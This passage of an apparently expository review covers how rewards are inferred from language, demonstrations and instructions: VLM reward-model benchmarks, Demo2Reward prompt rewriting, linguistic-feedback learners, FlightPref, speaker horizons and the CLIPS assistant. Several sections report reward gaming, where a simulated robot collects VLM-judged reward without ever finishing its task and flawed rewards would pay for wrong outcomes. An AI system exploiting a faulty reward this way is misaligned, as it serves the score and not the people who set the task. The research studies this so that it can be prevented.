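| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 5 | 0.851 | 1.234 |
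| Qwen3-VL 8B | 7 | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 16 | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22 | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The existing models all date from 2025, so the ranking does not show how well their successors would do. No model was reliable on every set of videos. For example, RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels.

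GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because Lee and colleagues also used it to plan the altered instructions and to filter out examples whose scores did not match its own judgement. People then checked every remaining test example, but they saw GPT-5 mini's reasoning and could only accept or discard each one. On RoboArena, where people gave the original scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the much lower-ranked Qwen3-VL 8B.

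The altered instructions and shortened videos were crucial to training. Training on the full data reduced the error of RoboReward 4B's base model, Qwen3-VL 4B, from 1.032 to 0.845. When the researchers left out these artificial failures and used only RoboArena and the successful demonstrations, the error was 1.450, worse than before training. The model still did well on RoboArena, with an error of 0.797, but the failures there all came from one type of robot. For the other robots, every training example showed a success, so little in the data taught the model that the same video should score differently under a different instruction.

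### What scoring errors do to a robot

Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result. On one task, putting a toy monkey on a towel, success rose from 5% before training to 75% with rewards from a person, 50% with rewards from RoboReward 8B, and only 10% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. On the other, opening a drawer, success rose from 10% to 90% with the person's rewards, 80% with RoboReward 8B's, and 45% with the Google model's.

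Some of the Google model's errors would be obvious to a person. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut, and 2 to one that opened it. It also gave 5 when the arm was holding the monkey above the towel, much as LC-RL had rewarded robots that arrived without putting the object down. When the researchers asked for a description of the video with the shut drawer, the model wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled. This mistake was about what happened in the video rather than what "pull the drawer out" means. An engineer cannot tell from a score alone which kind of mistake a model has made.

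Mean absolute error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so giving 5 to a complete failure counts the same as giving 1 to a success. But a robot in training learns more slowly if the model sometimes misses a success, whereas if the model rewards a failure, the robot may learn to produce that failure, especially if it is easier than the real task.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) showed this with a simulated robot that had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. They rewarded the robot at every step where a VLM judged the task complete. During training, the robot collected more and more of this reward but never completed the task.

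### Using demonstrations to rewrite the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues then developed Demo2Reward, which leaves the VLM unchanged and uses demonstrations to rewrite the instruction. In one simulated task, an arm must put a can into the correct one of four containers. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL 8B the benchmark's task description and asked whether the task was complete at the end of each clip. It recognised every success, but it answered yes for 26.1% of the clips in which the task was not yet complete, sometimes when the arm was only picking up the can.

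Demo2Reward starts with three expert demonstrations, along with labels that show at which steps the task is complete. It makes a clip ending at every step, so a demonstration of 100 steps provides 100 clips, most of them unfinished. A second VLM receives the current instruction, its error rates, one labelled demonstration and five clips that the first model judged wrongly, and proposes a new wording. The program tests this wording on all the clips and keeps it if it improves the objective:

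O(p) = TNR(p) + 0.01 × TPR(p)

Here p is the instruction, the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The program tries 100 rewrites in each of ten runs and uses the best instruction it finds.

Because the weight is only 0.01, false positives lower the score far more than missed finished clips do. In the can task, the original instruction scores 0.739 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.749. The best rewrite eliminated false positives but recognised only 68.8% of the finished clips, so it scores 1 + 0.01 × 0.688 = 1.007. An instruction that made the model reject everything would score 1.000, almost as much. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a run seldom recovered after reaching such an instruction, so they use several runs.

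| Task | False positives before | False positives after | Successes recognised before | Successes recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the can in its container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Place a nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |

Besides false positives, the original instructions also led the model to miss successes. In the stick task, it rejected every clip, so a robot would have received no reward whatever it did. In the square nut task, the rewritten instruction made the model miss more successes than the original had, but it still scored better on the objective.

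The rates in the table come from the same three demonstrations that Demo2Reward used to choose the wording, so they probably overstate how well the instructions work on new videos. Training robots with the resulting rewards is a better test. The rewritten instructions led to higher success than the originals on both the can and square nut tasks. On four other simulated tasks, the gain was up to 40%. Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a real arm to put a lid on a pot, using ten demonstrations for the rewriting. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written success test.

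A robot can learn from a reward model that misses many successes if the misses are random. If the model recognises 68.8% of successes at random and never rewards a failure, the expected reward for success is 0.688 instead of 1. This only scales the reward by a positive constant, so succeeding is still the best thing to do. Systematic misses can change what the robot learns. If the model never accepts a can that is slightly tilted, for example, the robot would learn to avoid tilting it, whether or not the person cares about tilt.

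Demo2Reward also did better than simply showing the demonstrations to the VLM. In tests on two tasks, the robot performed worse when the VLM had a successful demonstration to compare with each new video than when it had the instruction alone. Gumbsch and colleagues think the extra frames make the judgement harder.

Gumbsch and colleagues also tried RoboReward 8B, which had ranked first on Lee and colleagues' benchmark. It did not lead to consistent success on the simulated tasks, even though it was built on the same Qwen3-VL 8B model that Demo2Reward used. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that training on videos of real robots may not transfer well to simulated ones.

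### Instructions that fit the model

Many of the rewrites add details that a person would take for granted. For the can task, the new instruction requires the can to be stably in place, with the gripper no longer touching it and the arm at rest. These conditions address the mistake of giving a reward too early.

Other additions are harder to understand. In the stick task, the stick is blue, but the best instruction refers to a "red stick". Gumbsch and colleagues attribute this to visual artefacts near the gripper and argue that the wording matches how the model represents the scene. The new instruction also says that the box should be close to a green ball, which the original did not mention, so the word "red" may not be why it works better.

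Some rewrites also changed the task. The original description of the can task says that the can must go into "its corresponding container", while the rewrite accepts "a compartment of the container". All three demonstrations were successful, so no clip ended with the can in the wrong container, and nothing in the clips favored keeping that requirement. The rewrite lost information that the instruction gave and the demonstrations did not. This might not matter for a robot that starts by imitating successful demonstrations, but another robot could receive the full reward for using the wrong container.

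In another task, the original instruction was to grasp a cover and close a box with it. Two of the rewrites also required the box to be off the table. This extra requirement could come from a spurious correlation in the demonstrations or from another quirk in how the model interprets the images. These rewrites still rejected every unfinished clip, so the objective did not reveal the problem.

Lee and colleagues' altered instructions would help catch the container error. Testing the model on a video of the can going into the wrong container would show whether it still distinguishes between the containers. So would pairing a successful video with an instruction that names a different container. Neither test requires a new expert demonstration, but someone has to anticipate the mistake.

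The stick task shows that an instruction can be clear to a person and still fail as an input to a reward model. Most people would understand "Grasp a stick and pull a box with the stick", but with this wording the model recognised none of the successes. In Sumers and colleagues' collecting game, language worked badly when the teacher could not see the shapes and colours that the learner saw. A person writing for a VLM has a similar problem, because she does not know which features of the image affect its answer. Demonstrations with labelled endings can show where the model's scores differ from what she meant.

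The corrected wording is specific to one model and one set of images. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that it may overfit to the few demonstrations and fail if the visual conditions change. They suggest using demonstrations from several camera angles or keeping the rewrite close to the original instruction. Staying close to the original might also preserve requirements such as the correct container, and would make the instruction easier for a person to check. Someone who reads "red stick" and sees a blue one would reasonably assume the wording was a mistake and correct it, without knowing whether the model's scores depended on it.

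## Inferring rewards from remarks made in context

The reward models in the last section take a command that names the task in advance. People also comment on what a learner has just done, and many comments make sense only in context. A learner can infer nothing about the task from "Good job" unless it can link the praise to a specific behaviour. "The JetBlue flight" identifies one flight on a particular screen, but it may also show that the speaker likes the airline.

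For such remarks, the speaker model in the joint rule has to take the situation into account. Pragmatic inference works out what a speaker meant from her choice of words, often by considering what she could have said instead. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "some of the apples are red". A listener concludes that some are not, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

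### Turning comments into feature weights

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, used a variant of the collecting game in which a teacher types messages to a learner between rounds. In this variant, an object's colour determined whether it was good or bad, and its shape determined how good or bad it was. There are six ways to assign the three colours and six ways to assign the three shapes, so there are 36 possible reward functions. After recording 104 pairs of people over ten rounds, the researchers built three artificial learners.

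The "literal" learner splits a message at its punctuation and uses a standard sentiment program to rate each part from −30 to 30. It then identifies the features the remark is about, based on the kind of feedback.

| Kind of feedback | Example | Sentiment | What the remark is about | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | +17 | The objects the learner just collected | 63% |
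| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | +13 | The features named | 34% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | +17 | The objects in that corner | 6% |

The learner treats the sentiment ζ as a noisy measurement of the teacher's feature weights w:

ζ ~ Normal(f · w, ½)

The vector f marks the features that the remark is about, scaled so that its entries add up to one. Before any feedback, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 25. If μ and Σ are the current mean and covariance of the weights, Bayes' rule gives

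new μ = μ + Σf (ζ − f · μ) / (f · Σf + ½)

new Σ = Σ − (Σf)(Σf)ᵀ / (f · Σf + ½)

The mean moves in proportion to the gap between the teacher's sentiment and the sentiment the learner expected. After "The light-blue squares are high valued", the estimated weight of light-blue squares rises from 0 to 12.7, and its standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.7. No object in the game is worth more than 10, but the learner uses the weights only to choose between objects, so the overshoot may do little harm.

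Praise is less specific. Suppose the learner collects one pink circle and one pink square, and the teacher types "Keep it up excellent". Both weights rise to 16.3. The learner now knows their average to within about 0.7, but is exactly as uncertain about their difference as before. The teacher might love circles and only tolerate squares. Watching a teacher collect the same two objects would leave the same uncertainty.

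The "pragmatic" learner adds two assumptions. It treats a neutral remark as mild approval (+15), because teachers often typed just "pink circles", which the sentiment program rates as neutral. It also assumes that teachers mention what matters, so after each remark it lowers the weights of all the features the remark did not cover.

The third learner is a small neural network that takes a message and a count of the objects collected, and predicts nine weights. Sumers and colleagues trained it on 388 rounds from the human pairs, replaying each round under all 36 reward functions by swapping the colours and shapes along with the words for them.

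They then paired 148 new people with the artificial learners. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

With live teachers, the pragmatic learner came within two points of the human learners, even though only the humans saw their scores. An artificial learner could exceed the human average, because that average includes pairs in which the learner ignored the messages or the teacher misunderstood the game. The researchers estimate that the pragmatic learner outscored the literal one by 7.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9. They found no clear difference between the literal learner and the network.

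The assumption about unmentioned features is risky, since teachers in the earlier collecting game often left out things that mattered. It probably helped here because most kinds of object were not worth collecting.

The network had trouble with rare kinds of remark, such as descriptions of what was bad. It did better than the literal learner when the researchers pooled messages from many teachers, so the habits of individual teachers may have caused some of its errors. The two hand-built learners avoided some of these problems, but only because the researchers had written lists of words for the colours, shapes and corners.

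Reducing a remark to one number and a set of features also discards some of its content. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) therefore proposes training language models on the comments themselves. Little is lost when the comment is "Keep it up excellent", but a critique of a computer program may explain what is wrong and how to fix it. The drawback for reward inference is that a system trained this way has no explicit reward function to inspect or reuse.

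How much a learner can infer from a remark also depends on how many other situations the remark covers. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) measures this with the "transfer eluder dimension", which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which feedback on the earlier actions still leaves the reward of the next one uncertain. The sequence can be short if the teacher says that yellow is bad, because the learner then knows something about every yellow object, whereas a learner given only the score of each object may have to ask about many of them. When the dimension is small, learning from language can be more efficient than learning from rewards alone.

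### Choosing a flight in words

In the collecting game, each remark counted as one kind of feedback, but many remarks give two kinds at once. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied this with a flight-booking game called FlightPref. One player, the user, receives a hidden reward function that weights eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. In each round, both players see three flights, and the assistant has to book the one the user likes best. The assistant can guess or ask the user to describe it. A correct guess earns 25 points, a wrong one loses 100 and asking loses 20, so the user has reason to say things that will also help in later rounds.

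Lin and colleagues model the user as choosing her words for one of two purposes:

P(words | reward, flights) = α × P_action + (1 − α) × P_reward

P_action is the probability that she would use these words to point out the best flight on the screen. P_reward is the probability that she would use them to describe her preferences in general, whatever flights are available. The number α sets how much she cares about the current choice, and the researchers fixed it at 0.5.

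For example, a user might say "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when the only JetBlue flight on the screen is also the most expensive of the three. The probabilities below are invented. They assume that four candidate rewards are equally likely at first, and that a user who only wanted to point out this flight would call it "the JetBlue flight" half the time.

| Candidate reward | P_action | P_reward | Combined | Probability after the remark |
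|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue, ignores price | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.433 |
| Likes JetBlue, mildly prefers cheap flights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.333 |
| Likes expensive flights, ignores airline | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.200 |
| Likes cheap flights, ignores airline | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.033 |

P_action alone would give each of the first three candidates a probability of one third, because the same flight is best under all three. P_reward takes into account that she said "JetBlue" rather than "expensive", which makes a taste for expensive flights less likely. But P_reward alone would give the last two candidates the same probability, even though someone who wants cheap flights would be unlikely to ask for the most expensive one.

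The two terms are added, whereas the joint rule for demonstrations and words multiplies its factors. Adding them reflects uncertainty about why the user chose these words, so one term can partly make up for the other. For example, the last candidate has a P_action of zero but keeps a small probability because the user might have been describing her tastes in general. This game also has no separate demonstration, so the assistant has to infer from the words which flight she means, and a mistake there can lead to a wrong conclusion about the reward. Lin and colleagues suggest that an app could let the user click on the flight as well, which would give the model a real demonstration.

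The researchers collected 2,568 remarks from 813 games between online workers and kept the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation. After each remark, the model updated its estimate of the user's reward function. The researchers then tested this estimate on 1,000 new sets of three flights, with no further help from the user.

| Model | Accuracy on new flights |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% |
| P_action only | 52.8% |
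| P_reward only | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Exact knowledge of three of the eight weights | 60.2% |
| Better of the two single models, chosen with hindsight | 62.9% |

The combined model outperforms P_reward alone by a small but statistically significant margin, and P_action alone by a larger margin. The second comparison is relevant to earlier methods like LC-RL, which inferred rewards only from the actions that the words referred to.

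P_reward helped most early in a game, when the user tended to mention her strongest preferences. Later she often repeated these, while her flight choices continued to provide evidence about her other preferences. P_reward also did much better than P_action on "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!", while P_action did much better on "the cheaper the better". The last row of the table shows that a model better at predicting when each term is reliable could gain several more points.

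These accuracies come from players who communicated unusually well about preferences that the researchers had assigned to them. Real customers would probably be harder to understand in some ways, but they might be easier in others, because an assistant could start by assuming that most people prefer cheap flights. In FlightPref, every preference was equally likely.

### Instructions, reward descriptions and the speaker's horizon

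Lin and colleagues fixed how much the user thinks about later choices. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when this varies. They define a speaker's horizon, H, as the number of choices she wants her words to cover.

Their setting builds on the "signaling bandits" of *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021), games in which a speaker gives partial information about rewards to someone who has to choose. A tourist picks one mushroom from a patch with three kinds, and a guide who knows what every kind is worth may say one thing first. Green mushrooms are worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2. Spots add 1 point, stripes subtract 1 and a solid colour adds nothing. The nine possible kinds range from striped blue at −3 to spotted green at 3.

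The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a reward description, such as "blue is −2". A literal listener follows the instruction if that mushroom is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. After a description, the literal listener updates its belief about the feature named and knows nothing about the rest. The guide knows her own patch but not the ones the tourist will visit later, so she values a remark u by

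U(u) = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a random patch

Like a demonstrator choosing actions, the speaker is noisily rational and chooses utterance u with probability proportional to exp(β × U(u)).

Suppose her patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3). With the paper's listener settings, five possible remarks have the following values.

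| Remark | H = 1 | Average in a random patch | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | 1.28 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

A guide who cares only about this patch does best with the instruction. If the tourist will visit three more patches, she should warn about blue mushrooms. With a horizon of ten patches, she should praise green mushrooms, even though this patch has none and the tourist will have to pick at random this time. The instruction generalises badly because only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom.

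The instruction's advantage at H = 1 is tiny here because there are only three mushrooms to choose from, so one description is often enough to identify the best. Sumers and colleagues found that instructions become more useful as the number of options grows.

### Guessing the horizon

A pragmatic listener reverses this model to infer which reward functions would have led a guide to say what she said. To do this, it must know her horizon. If it assumes too long a horizon, it infers more from her words than they support.

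For example, in the mushroom patch above, suppose the listener is sure of every value except green's, which is equally likely to be 2 or 0. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that β = 3 and that the guide can give only the instruction "take the spotted red one" or one of the descriptions "blue is −2" and "green is +2". She gives the instruction.

- If the listener assumes H = 1, it learns nothing about green. There is no green mushroom in the patch, so its value does not affect what she would say.
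- If the listener assumes H = 4, the odds become 2.7 to 1 that green is worthless. A guide who was thinking of later patches and knew that green was worth 2 would have given this instruction with probability 0.13. If green were worthless, the probability would have been 0.36.

In fact green is worth 2, and the guide was thinking only about the patch in front of her. The listener has treated her silence about green as evidence, and will be too reluctant to pick the best mushrooms in other patches.

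One solution is to infer the horizon together with the reward. In the example, suppose the listener starts with even odds on H = 1 and H = 4. The instruction is evidence that the guide has a short horizon, and raises the probability of H = 1 to 0.68. The listener still wrongly favors the view that green is worthless, but much less strongly, at odds of 1.35 to 1.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues tested this in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), using simulations where every speaker had a horizon of 1. Listeners that assumed a longer horizon earned less in future patches than the literal listener, which makes no pragmatic inference. A listener that considered six possible horizons, from 1 to 10, drew more cautious conclusions and avoided this loss.

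### What human guides said

The experiment in *How to talk so AI will learn* replaced the simulated guides with people. The 99 participants who passed the comprehension and attention checks each advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 remarks. Each tourist was about to visit one, two or four patches, and the guide could see only the first. Guides chose an instruction or a description from drop-down menus and never learned what the tourists then picked.

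People behaved much as the model predicts. Nearly all used both types of remark, and they preferred to give instructions to tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions to the others.

The researchers then gave the remarks to several listeners and calculated how well each would do in a random patch, where perfect choices would earn 1.75 points on average. In a separate simulation, each listener could also learn from noisy feedback on its choices. Regret is the number of points a listener lost over 25 choices compared with always choosing the best mushroom.

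| Listener | Reward in a random patch | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

When the listener had only the remark to learn from, inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to people not following the theory exactly. For example, a guide might speak as if her tourist had one patch to visit when he had two. Once listeners could also learn from experience, knowing the true horizon worked slightly better.

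Assuming H = 4 did less harm here than might be expected from the simulations. The listener that assumed it beat both the literal listener and the one that assumed H = 1. But about two thirds of these tourists had at least one more patch to visit, so a long horizon was often a reasonable guess, whereas the simulations covered the case where it is always wrong.

Nearly all the benefit of pragmatic inference came from instructions. The listener that inferred the horizon earned an average of 0.42 points more than the literal listener for the 1,203 instructions, and 0.07 points less for the 1,569 descriptions. A literal listener can't use an instruction when the mushroom it names is missing. From an instruction to pick a red spotted mushroom, the pragmatic listener can conclude that red and spotted are probably better than the alternatives in that patch, and use this elsewhere.

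Descriptions already state something general, so there was less to gain, and the speaker model was wrong about how guides use them. It assumes that the guide cares only about the tourist's points and will exaggerate if that helps. In the patch above, the false "spotted is +2" is worth more than the true "spotted is +1" at every horizon, because it makes the tourist more certain to pick the spotted mushroom. A listener with this model therefore still considers +2 plausible after hearing "spotted is +1". But the human guides almost always told the truth, so the literal reading worked better. The researchers suggest a speaker model that values truth as well as reward.

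Of the instructions people gave, 57% named a mushroom that was not the best overall, usually because the best one was not in the patch. Even when the literal listener could learn from experience, it kept choosing the named mushroom whenever it appeared, despite evidence that another one nearby was worth more. A learner that has to act on its own does better to treat an instruction as evidence about the reward than as a permanent order.

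The menus made these inferences easier than they would be in conversation. Each guide chose a single remark from only 25 options, and the listener knew exactly what every word referred to. In FlightPref, where people typed freely, Lin and colleagues had to approximate the set of possible remarks with short phrases from their training data.

### Current language models

A language model might be able to do all this without an explicit speaker model, because it has been trained on far more ways of phrasing a preference than any list of 25 remarks contains. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect and covers only parts of the problem, and many of the models tested are older or smaller than the current leading ones.

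The closest follow-up to FlightPref, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the remarks. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The user's hidden weights take the same five values as in FlightPref, from −1 to 1, but cover four features instead of eight. The main model studied was Gemma-2 9B, which Google released in 2024.

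Without special training, the model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendation about one time in three, the rate expected by chance. It agreed 69% of the time after training on the users' true choices, and 84% after training on the Bayesian assistant's own recommendations, which are sometimes wrong. This measure favours the model trained on the assistant's recommendations, but such training might still help because nobody could know a user's true preferences after one round. Training on the true choices therefore partly rewards lucky guesses, while the assistant's recommendations reflect only what the evidence supports.

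Tsvilodub and colleagues also examined the models' internals and found that the one trained on true choices held more information about the user's preferences than it used in its recommendations. If the same is true of remarks, a poor recommendation would not prove that a model had failed to infer the speaker's preferences.

*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) compares how well language models chose among options, including flights, with and without a sentence from the user about what she wanted. With one of the two selection methods, the sentence helped a Llama model on all four datasets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model built for efficiency, the results with and without the sentence overlapped in most settings. Using a preference the user has stated is easier than inferring one from "the JetBlue flight".

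*PragReST* (2026) describes pragmatic inference as a continuing weakness of language models, though the studies it cites in support date from 2023 to 2025. Its remedy resembles the speaker models above. A language model generates its own practice problems and learns to compare what a speaker said with what she would probably have said if she had meant something else.

Another option is to use a language model to interpret the wording and Bayes' rule to infer the preferences. *Where and What* (2026) does this for shopping conversations, on the grounds that language models often struggle to separate subtle preferences from the surface of a conversation. A language model first converts the dialogue into short records of what the user intends and which attributes she mentions. The system then infers which item a person would have to want in order to speak this way. Like Lin and colleagues, its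 developers could not compute the speaker's probabilities exactly, because there are too many things a person might say.

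## Inferring a goal from actions and instructions together

In FlightPref and the mushroom game, the listener had only the speaker's words. But people often give instructions during a task and expect the listener to have noticed what they were doing. If someone puts three plates on a table and then asks for the forks and knives, a helper can tell from the plates that she wants three of each.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant called cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), which uses both a person's actions and her instructions to infer her goal. Inverse planning means inferring a person's goal by considering which goals would make her actions sensible. CLIPS applies this to her instructions as well, then chooses how to help.

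Its main test is a grid puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which a human and a robot take turns. The human wants one of four coloured gems. Each door opens only with a key of the same colour, and each key works once. The robot can fetch keys and unlock doors but cannot pick up gems.

### A person who plans for two

CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal and works out a joint plan for her own actions and the robot's. A fuller model would include what she thinks the robot believes about her, what the robot thinks she believes, and so on. CLIPS avoids this regress by treating the person and the robot as a team with one plan.

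The joint plan is noisily rational at each step:

P(actions | state, goal) ∝ exp(−β × expected cost of reaching the goal after these actions)

A cost is a negative reward, so this is the familiar model of a demonstrator applied one step at a time. Computing the cost from every state would take too long, so CLIPS searches ahead from the states next to the current one and reuses the results later. The person's level of care is unknown, so CLIPS considers 33 values of β, from 1/8 to 32.

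The person may also speak, and CLIPS models this in three steps:

1. It follows the joint plan for a while and keeps only the actions worth mentioning. In the puzzle, these are picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors.
2. It takes a random selection of up to three of these actions and writes them as a formal command, such as "robot unlocks a door, where the door is blue".
3. A language model translates the command into English.

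CLIPS uses the language model to score the sentence the person actually said. The prompt contains 18 commands with English translations, followed by the command in question, and CLIPS reads off the probability that the model gives to her sentence. "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" is a likely translation of a command to unlock a blue door and a very unlikely one of a command about a red door. Several commands could lie behind the same sentence, so CLIPS adds them up:

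P(words | plan) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

The language model does not receive the map or infer the goal. For the puzzle, the researchers used Curie, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. They chose a model that had not been fine-tuned on instructions or human preferences, because that can make a model's probabilities overconfident.

At each step, CLIPS updates the weight of every goal and rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

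new weight ∝ old weight × P(her action | plan for this goal) × P(her words | plan for this goal)

If she says nothing, the last factor covers only her decision to stay silent. The whole rule is the joint rule for demonstrations and words, except that both now depend on the goal through a plan.

An instruction in this model is a partial list of planned actions, so it cannot distinguish two goals that lead to the same joint plan. But it can reveal what the person giving it expects the robot to do, which their own movements may not show.

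### The blue door

An earlier version of the model was an outside observer watching both players. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) details one problem in which the human can walk straight to the green gem, but a red door and a blue door separate her from the robot and the other three gems. The quickest way to the red gem is through the red door, and to the yellow or blue gem, through the blue door. Before anyone moves, she says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

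She does not say in this request which gem she wants. But she would need no help to reach the green gem, and she would have asked for the red door if she wanted the red gem. After the request, both the model and human observers rated the yellow and blue gems as more likely. The robot then fetched the blue key and opened the door, and she walked towards the blue gem.

The following calculation uses this layout with invented probabilities. If she wants the blue or yellow gem, the plan gives two equally likely commands, to pick up the blue key or to unlock the blue door. The language model gives her sentence a probability of 0.002 after the first command and 0.040 after the second, so P(words | plan) is the average, 0.021. It is 0.001 if she wants the red gem and 0.0005 if she wants the green one.

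Suppose that at each move she chooses between a step on the shortest route to her goal and a step that adds two units of cost. With β = 1, she chooses the first with probability 0.88. A step towards the blue door is on the shortest route to either the blue or the yellow gem, but the steps after the door opens are on the shortest route only to the blue gem.

| Evidence so far | Blue | Yellow | Red | Green | Blue, from movements alone |
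|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Her request | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.250 |
| A step towards the blue door | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.440 |
| A step towards the blue gem | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.853 |
| Another step towards the blue gem | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.977 |

The request almost eliminates red and green but leaves blue and yellow tied. Her last two steps break the tie. By then, an observer who had not heard the request would have reached nearly the same conclusion.

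Ying and colleagues found the same pattern across 20 problems. They asked 120 people to guess the goal and showed the instructions to half of them. The table gives the average probability that the model and the participants assigned to the true goal.

| Observer | Before any action | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
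| People, with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

For a model that already had the instruction, the first half of the actions added almost no information, because they mostly confirmed what the person had asked for. The later actions clarified what the instruction had left unspecified.

### Choosing how to help

An observer can treat both players' actions as evidence about their shared goal, but the robot should not do this with its own actions. If it has stood still, it might conclude from its own inaction that the human wants something she can get without help. CLIPS therefore updates its beliefs only on what the human does and says.

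CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals according to their weights. In one problem, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door, and two doors, Door 2 and Door 3, are red. Door 2 offers the quickest way to the blue gem, to which CLIPS assigns a higher probability of being her goal, but using the key there would put the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems, so CLIPS unlocks it. The researchers also tried a version that picks one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and follows the best plan for it. That version unlocked Door 2 in 66% of cases.

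CLIPS can also correct an incomplete request. When a player asked for one red key but needed two to reach the red gem, the robot picked up both. In another problem, the player asked for "the red key" when there were three, and the robot chose the one she needed to reach the yellow gem.

### Tests in the puzzle and in a simulated home

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the puzzle and 25 for VirtualHome, a household simulator with goals such as setting a table and gathering ingredients. In each problem, the assistant saw some of the human's actions and received an instruction (sometimes two in VirtualHome), then had to help without updating its beliefs any further.

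The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions. They also tested a literal assistant, which inferred a command from the sentence without considering the person's goal, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. One hundred people also judged the puzzle problems. In the table, precision is the share of the chosen keys or doors that were right, and recall is the share of the right ones that the assistant chose. Plan lengths are relative to those of CLIPS.

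| Method | True goal, puzzle | Precision, puzzle | Recall, puzzle | Plan length, puzzle | True goal, VirtualHome | Plan length, VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal (efficient version in the puzzle) | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
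| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – | – |

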